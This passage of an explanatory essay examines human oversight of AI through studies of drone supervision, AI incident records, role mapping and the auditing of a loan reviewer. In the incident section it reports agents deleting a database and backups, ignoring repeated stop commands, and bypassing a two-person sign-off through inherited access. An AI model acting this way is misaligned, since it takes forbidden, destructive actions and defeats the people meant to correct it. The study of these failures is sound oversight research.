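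One reply is that oversight fails when organisations set it up badly, and they can set it up better. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) draws on Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an overseer can be effective and morally responsible if she understands what is going wrong and can change the outcome. On this view, the clinicians and bankers above needed better conditions, and their failures don't show that oversight is hopeless.

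Reviewers can sometimes help. People improved on AI in experiments where they were better at the task to begin with, and the Wisconsin judge avoided a good deal of unnecessary bail that the PSA would have recommended. But a law that requires a reviewer everywhere also covers settings where the software is better than the reviewer, and in those settings letting the reviewer decide reduced accuracy on average. Green's demand for evidence in each setting is therefore still justified, because there is no other way to know whether the conditions are good enough for a reviewer to help.

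### A drone with six options, or one

Faas and colleagues tested one way of improving the conditions, by having software remove the dangerous options. They recruited people online to supervise a simulated delivery drone and analysed the results of 274 of them. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into trouble, for example in bad weather. Ten seconds after the trouble began, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

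One group could select any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In all of the first nine videos, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience a failure. The participants then rated how responsible they felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Two, four or six options | One option |
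|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first nine videos | No significant difference between these groups | Higher |
| Time to decide | No significant difference between these groups | Shorter |
| Felt responsibility | No significant difference between these groups | Lower |

The design almost guaranteed that the single-option group would be more accurate. Its members could press only the correct button, so anyone who pressed it was right, even without watching the video, and so the improvement came from the software. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, these participants were doing trivial monitoring, since they could only accept or reject the AI's choice, while everyone else performed an endpoint action.

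More surprisingly, people with two options did no better than people with six, even though picking at random would be right half the time with two options and only a sixth of the time with six. A likely explanation is that the AI removed the least suitable actions, which few people would have chosen anyway, and left people with the hard part of the decision. If the lender's software greyed out "approve the full amount" for an applicant with no income, the reviewer's accuracy probably wouldn't change much either.

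People in the single-option group also felt that they knew less and had less of a part in causing the crash. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They add that the software improved performance only when people had no meaningful choice left, and they question what purpose the person served in that case.

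Feeling responsible is different from being morally responsible. In the tenth video, none of the six actions would have saved the drone, yet people who could choose among all six felt more responsible for the crash than people who had only one. Their ratings followed the number of buttons on the screen, or at least whether there was more than one, rather than the control they actually had. An organisation could exploit this by letting a reviewer choose among three versions of the same refusal. She might well feel responsible for a decision she could not have changed. Faas and colleagues warn about such "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not count as oversight under the EU AI Act.

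Some of the gap in felt responsibility may also reflect what the participants had done earlier. People with more options made more mistakes in the first nine videos, so they had probably caused some crashes themselves by the time they answered the questions. The single-option group had mostly seen one crash, after pressing the only button they had.

The paper is also unclear about how responsible participants thought the AI was. The abstract reports no difference between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. Views of the developer's responsibility did not differ. The study didn't cover the responsibility of the company that uses the drone. The equivalent company in lending is the lender, which would have the most say over what the reviewer's screen looks like.

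Few participants rejected all the actions. Even with only one option, participants did so in just 22 of about 700 decisions. This suggests that a "none of these" button adds little unless pressing it does something useful. The low rate isn't a sign of blind trust, because rejecting everything could not rescue the drone.

### When the AI acts by itself

AI agents may finish a long series of actions before anyone looks, so experiments on single decisions are weak evidence of how well people supervise them. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched two public databases of AI incidents and kept 695 cases from 2016 to 2026 in which the failure arose between an AI system and the people who used or encountered it. They sorted the failures into 12 types. They also marked each case as low autonomy if a person took part in each step, or high autonomy if the agent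 took the lead and the person delegated the task, approved what the agent proposed or observed what it had done.

All 12 types occurred at both levels. Four of them concern what a supervisor can do after an error.

| Failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | A high-autonomy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it spreads | 114 | 38 | An agent wrote a login check that admitted the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 apps went out with it |
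| Someone notices, but too late to step in | 6 | 54 | A coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| An attempt to stop the system or take over fails | 25 | 17 | An agent went on deleting a user's emails after she repeatedly told it to stop |
| Nobody can repair the damage | 22 | 20 | An agent erased a whole section of a disk with a command that bypassed the recycle bin |

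These columns don't give failure rates, because incident databases don't record how many times people used such systems. Suppose the 453 low-autonomy incidents came from 10 billion uses and the 242 high-autonomy incidents from 1 billion. The rates would then be about 45 and 242 per billion, and high autonomy would look about five times as dangerous. If the usage totals were swapped, the rates would be about 453 and 24 per billion, and low autonomy would look far more dangerous.

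Publicity also distorts the numbers, because the databases probably contain too many severe failures, consumer products and stories from the English-language press. The high-autonomy cases are mostly recent, so a difference between the columns could come from newer products or from changes in what journalists cover. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection.

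Even a complete record of public incidents wouldn't be enough to measure how much harm human reviewers prevent. When a reviewer stops a harmful action in time, there is usually no incident to report, so incident databases contain the failures that people missed and almost none of the ones they caught.

Wang and colleagues go further than their data allow when they write that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure "rather than whether it produces one". They found all 12 types of failure at low autonomy, which shows that each type can happen there but not that they happen as often as at high autonomy. They also acknowledge that they built the categories from mostly low-autonomy cases, which makes it less surprising that the high-autonomy cases fitted them. Their scheme counts an agent as high autonomy even when a person approves its proposals, so the two columns don't compare supervised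 agents with unsupervised ones.

The individual cases are more useful than the totals because they show how an approval step can fail. Amazon required two people to sign off on changes to its live systems. An engineer assigned Amazon's Kiro agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the sign-off. The agent deleted and recreated the environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. In another case, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a deceptive request, and the firm did not require approval for that operation. Nobody reviewed either action beforehand, so neither failure was due to a careless reviewer.

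When an agent does ask for approval, the user may give it without reading the request. An approval rate is weak evidence of this. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a month and 10 of them are harmful. A user who reads every request and declines only those 10 approves 99%, while a user who reads nothing and approves everything approves 100%. If the second user declines 10 requests at random, perhaps by clicking the wrong button, both users approve 99%, but the second declines only 0.1 harmful requests on average. To tell these users apart, an organisation would have to know which requests were harmful, for example because it had planted them.

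## How can an organisation test whether its assigned roles are real?

An organisation can plant harmful requests to find out whether a user reads what an agent sends for approval. Earlier, while engineers are still building the system, it can look for roles that nobody could perform.

### Mapping the roles

In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) propose drawing a map of who does what in a safety-critical AI system. The map contains actors (people, institutions and AI systems), tasks, and resources, such as a prediction or a database, that one actor produces and another uses. Labelled arrows can show that an actor is responsible for a task, and in what sense, that an actor uses a resource, or that one actor is subordinate to another.

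The lender's map would have arrows from the vendor to training the model, from the model to scoring applications, and from the reviewer to catching wrongful refusals. The reviewer uses the score and the applicant's file for her task. She is subordinate to the manager, whose task is to set her quota.

A team of experts then uses a list of guidewords to consider what would happen if each task or resource on the map were missing, late, insufficient and so on. Engineers use this technique to find hazards in industrial processes.

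| Guideword | What the team might find at the lender |
|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody checks the refusals about which the software is confident |
| Overloaded | The reviewer must catch mistakes in 1,000 files but has time for 50 |
| Misassigned | The reviewer answers for the cut-off, which only the manager can change |
| Duplicated or conflicting | Two reviewers can phone an applicant's employer, and each expects the other to do it |
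| Late | The software's warning reaches the reviewer after the letter has gone out |
| Insufficient | The reviewer gets a score without the applicant's photograph |
| Incorrect | A clerk mistypes an age, and the software uses it |

Filling these gaps can overburden the person involved. Ryan and colleagues mapped a tool they were developing to predict which patients with type 2 diabetes are at high risk of complications, such as a heart attack, within six months. They saw that its predictions might be wrong or conflict with the clinician's view, and that its explanations might add little. Their remedies included having the clinician discuss the case with the patient and rely on clinical expertise. Each remedy is sensible, but together they would lengthen consultations and could leave the clinician managing more risk than before. Ryan and colleagues worry that the clinician would become a "liability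 sink", which is close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

Their other example is the Tempe crash, where the map connects the car's late warning to Uber's weak risk analysis. They already knew how that case had ended, so it doesn't show that the method can find problems in advance. They acknowledge that proper validation would require evidence that a map had uncovered real problems and helped to fix them. So far they have relied mainly on expert review.

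### What an ordinary chart leaves out

Many organisations have a responsibility chart, often called a RACI chart. For each task, it lists who does the work (responsible), who approves it and answers for it (accountable), whom to consult and whom to inform. The lender's row for reviewing refusals might name the reviewer, the manager, the vendor and the compliance officer, in that order. The row would not show how much time the reviewer had for each file or whether she could reverse a refusal.

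Ryan and colleagues' map is better on information, because it includes the resources she uses, and somewhat better on power, because it includes who is subordinate to whom. But it has no arrow for "can change". The team should therefore add "reverse a refusal" as a separate task and check who can do it.

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, include a responsibility chart in their advice to smaller companies on using AI agents. It makes the business owner accountable for monitoring quality and the IT or security owner accountable for responding to incidents, but it has no row for approving individual outputs. Elsewhere, they say that a reviewer needs time, criteria, evidence, training and the authority to reject or correct an output. Without these, they warn, the person is "formally responsible but practically powerless", a problem their own chart would not reveal. The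 paper sets out a position and reports no field data, so it is unclear how well the chart works in practice.

Role charts can also be wrong about who decides. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) analysed two engineers' diaries about building a customer-support chatbot, along with interviews with eight AI experts. It found that people negotiated decision authority according to their expertise, the task and their confidence in the system's output, and often went beyond their formal roles. One chatbot and eight interviews can't establish how common this is. A lender can test its own chart with little effort by taking ten past reversals and tracing who made each one.

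*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that covers more than a chart does, including each overseer's skills and authority, the signals they receive and the resources they lack. It also distinguishes between people who correct single outputs, those who monitor and retrain the system, and those who enforce rules and contracts. When the researchers filled it in for a hiring system, they noticed that having two designated overseers could diffuse responsibility, though on a chart the second might have looked like extra protection.

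### Four conditions for the person in the role

Even a well-designed role can go to someone who is unable or unwilling to perform it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Understanding: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it.
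- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and follow through with it.
- Power to intervene: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

Gaube and colleagues divide understanding into parts that an organisation can check separately: whether the information reaches the overseer, whether she notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. At the lender, the photograph of the grown man may be missing from the reviewer's screen or hidden behind a tab, or she may see it and assume it shows the applicant's father.

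An organisation can undermine the other conditions too. A stop button that doesn't work gives the overseer no power. If the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, she lacks self-control, however conscientious she is. Her intentions may suffer if she has conflicting duties, like a manager who must prevent unfair hiring but also invite only the candidates who look best. Sterz and colleagues add that accountability can backfire. If the lender's reviewer must write a report whenever she reverses a refusal, but not when she confirms one, she has a reason to confirm refusals.

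On their account, someone who has understanding, self-control and power is also morally responsible. The time and information that would help the reviewer catch mistakes would therefore also make it fair to blame her for missing them.

### Where to look for failures

Chiodo and colleagues sort the ways these arrangements fail into five categories, which an auditor can use to decide where to look. The categories began in consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022, before AI agents were in wide use.

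| Source of failure | What could go wrong at the lender | One check |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The software scores a contradictory record as if it were sound | Submit a test file with a child's age and an adult's photograph |
| Workflow | The reviewer's decision comes too late to matter | Have her reverse a test refusal and see whether the letter still goes out |
| Interface | She misreads a score or a blank field | Show reviewers sample screens and ask what each one means |
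| Person | She gets tired or follows the software without checking | Compare how many planted errors she catches early and late in the day |
| Outside pressures | The lender's targets penalise careful reading | Compare the performance ratings of reviewers who reverse many refusals and few |

Only the fourth check mainly tests the reviewer, and it should come last. If she misses planted errors because the screen hides the photograph, an auditor who tests only her will blame her for a fault in the software.

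### Auditing 10,000 refusals

Suppose the lender fixes what these checks reveal and gives the reviewer time to open every refusal. Of 10,000 refusals by the software, 300 are wrong, meaning that the software relied on a false fact or broke the lender's own rules. (Under this definition, the lender doesn't have to guess whether a refused applicant would have repaid.) She reverses 30% of the wrong refusals, which is 90, and 1% of the 9,700 correct ones, which is 97. The errors that remain are

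210 + 97 = 307

The software alone would have made 300 errors, so she adds 7, even though she is 30 times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a correct one. Correct refusals are so much more common that wrongly reversing 1% of them creates more errors than she fixes.

The manager's dashboard would show only that she reversed 187 of the 10,000 refusals, an override rate of 1.87%. Those reversals would leave 113 errors if they all corrected mistakes, and 487 if none did. Koch and Wellbrock think the override rate may be the most important figure to track, but recommend reading it alongside sample audits and the severity of errors.

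The lender can have two senior colleagues recheck the 187 files. If they find 90 good reversals and 97 bad ones, her reversals added a net 7 errors to this batch. A difference that small could be chance, and in another 10,000 files her result might easily be 20 errors better or worse. The recheck also doesn't show how many mistakes she missed.

For that, the lender can plant errors. Over several weeks it mixes 200 invented applications, all wrongly refused, into her normal queue, and makes sure that no letters go out for them. If she catches 60, her estimated catch rate is 30%, with a 95% margin of error of

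1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.06

so the true rate is probably between about 24% and 36%. The lender can combine this with the recheck. If her 90 good reversals are 30% of the real mistakes, there were 300 mistakes and she missed 210. With a catch rate of 36% she missed about 160, and with 24% about 285.

This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If she catches 30% of the planted errors but only 20% of the real ones, then there were 450 real mistakes and she missed 360. The average can also hide differences between types of error. She might have caught 55 of 100 planted files with a contradictory age, but only 5 of 100 in which the software had misread a foreign bank statement. The lender would then know that she needs better training or better information on foreign bank statements.

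### When one error is worse than the other

Few lenders or applicants would consider a wrongful refusal and an unjustified loan equally bad, so the totals below weight each error by how serious it is. The less serious kind counts as 1.

| Relative cost | Software alone | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 300 | 307 |
| Wrongful refusal twice as bad | 600 | 517 |
| Unjustified loan three times as bad | 300 | 501 |

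Her reversals do more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.08 times (97/90) as bad as an unjustified loan. The totals leave out her pay. At two minutes a file, 10,000 reviews take about 333 hours, or 3.7 hours for each wrongful refusal she corrects.

The lender should write down the weights before the audit. A manager who has already seen the results could choose weights that make the existing arrangement look good.

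### Why there is no agreed threshold

The AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems to be effective but sets no minimum catch rate. Such a minimum would be a poor test by itself, because a reviewer who reversed every refusal would catch all 300 mistakes but create 9,700 new ones.

Researchers also disagree about what effectiveness means. Sterz and colleagues define it by the overseer's situation and intentions, and leave open how much is enough in a given context. Gaube and colleagues define it by results, as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either the person or the AI would alone. The lender's reviewer might manage the first, since she could process applications by hand if the software broke down. She detects some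 errors but misses most. She doesn't manage the third, because she and the software together make more errors than the software alone.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing whether an organisation meets the legal requirement. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button, or researchers can observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors and override them correctly. The lender's reviewer could pass every item on the checklist and still add 7 errors. Measuring her work would reveal this, but it costs much more, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often the lender would have to repeat the test as the software and staff change.

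Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and moving to an empirical test if the results are unclear. Under this plan, the lender would skip the empirical test because its checklist would give a clear pass. It would be safer to base the decision to test on how much harm a missed error could do.

The difficulty comes partly from what the law is meant to protect. Fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Baum and Laux similarly argue that there is no "ground truth" to settle when a system is safe enough. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can justify its choice afterwards as the best possible.

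They expect this uncertainty to be hardest on small businesses, which may have no compliance department. Small businesses also learn less from the same kind of audit. If a small lender plants 20 errors and its reviewer catches 6, her catch rate is again 30%, but with the margin of error, her true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

Software can do some of the checking. In *Governance-as-Code* (2026), automated AI Act checks reproduced every finding of a 72-hour manual audit of a chatbot in 18 hours, including 14 hours of human review of the failures the software had flagged. But the threshold for oversight still depends on expert judgement. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) concludes that many such tools do not assess requirements that need evidence about an organisation's processes, including how it has designed human oversight.

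*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until late 2027, contracts will settle whether a human fallback is real, if anything does. Courts can also examine a reviewer's work under Article 22 of the GDPR, as the Amsterdam court did in the Uber case. But a contract can set a numerical standard. The lender could require the vendor to supply realistic test files, and the two could agree in advance on how many errors a trained reviewer should catch with the vendor's screen.

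### What an approval record can prove

Audits depend on records, and AI agents that write software leave plenty of them. An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone can review before merging it into the main code. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the documentation of four coding agents and the platform controls that apply to them with 18 policy documents from seven providers. For each of nine events, from assigning a task to deploying the code, they looked for who may act, who did act, who must check the work, who is responsible under the terms, and what record remains.

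In these documents, Farrag and Saber found no record designed to show that users had done the checking the terms require. An approval shows that a party with the authority to approve a change did so, but not what that party understood. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether the review approved the change. Farrag and Saber point out that approvals recorded little about a reviewer's understanding long before AI agents existed.

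The approver may no longer be a person. The terms for Cursor, one of the four agents, make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its documentation describes a product that does the evaluation itself and records the result as an approval. For merging, two of the four tools require a person to act, one allows an agent to approve changes below a preset risk threshold, and one only gives advice. An auditor who counted approvals without checking who gave them could mistake an agent's approval for human review.

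Farrag and Saber studied what companies publish, so they can't tell how carefully developers review code in practice. Proving that something is missing from a large set of documents is also hard. Other readers tested eight of the study's claims that something was missing and refuted five, and the researchers revised the paper. The revised version is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

If the lender replaced its scoring model with an agent, its log would need to record whether a person or a program gave each approval. It could also record which documents the reviewer opened, how long she spent on them and what reason she gave. But someone can open every document, wait two minutes and type a stock reason without thinking about the applicant. To test the log, the lender can compare the entries for the 60 planted errors she caught with those for the 140 she missed. If the entries look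 alike apart from the decision, the lender can't use the log to tell a careful review from a careless one.
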